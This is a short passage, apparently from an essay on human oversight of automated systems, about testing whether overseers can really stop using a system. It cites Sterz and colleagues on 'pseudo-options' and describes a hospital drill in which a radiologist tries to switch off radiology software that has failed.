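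Authority to stop using the system is harder to measure, because if nobody stops it for a year, it may have worked well or people may have been afraid to stop it. Sterz and colleagues distinguish real options from "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that routinely ignores what the overseer does. A hospital can test for pseudo-options by giving a radiologist on an ordinary shift a set of films on which the software has failed. The hospital then records whether she can switch the software off without a manager's permission, how long that takes and whether the department can read its films without the software that day.
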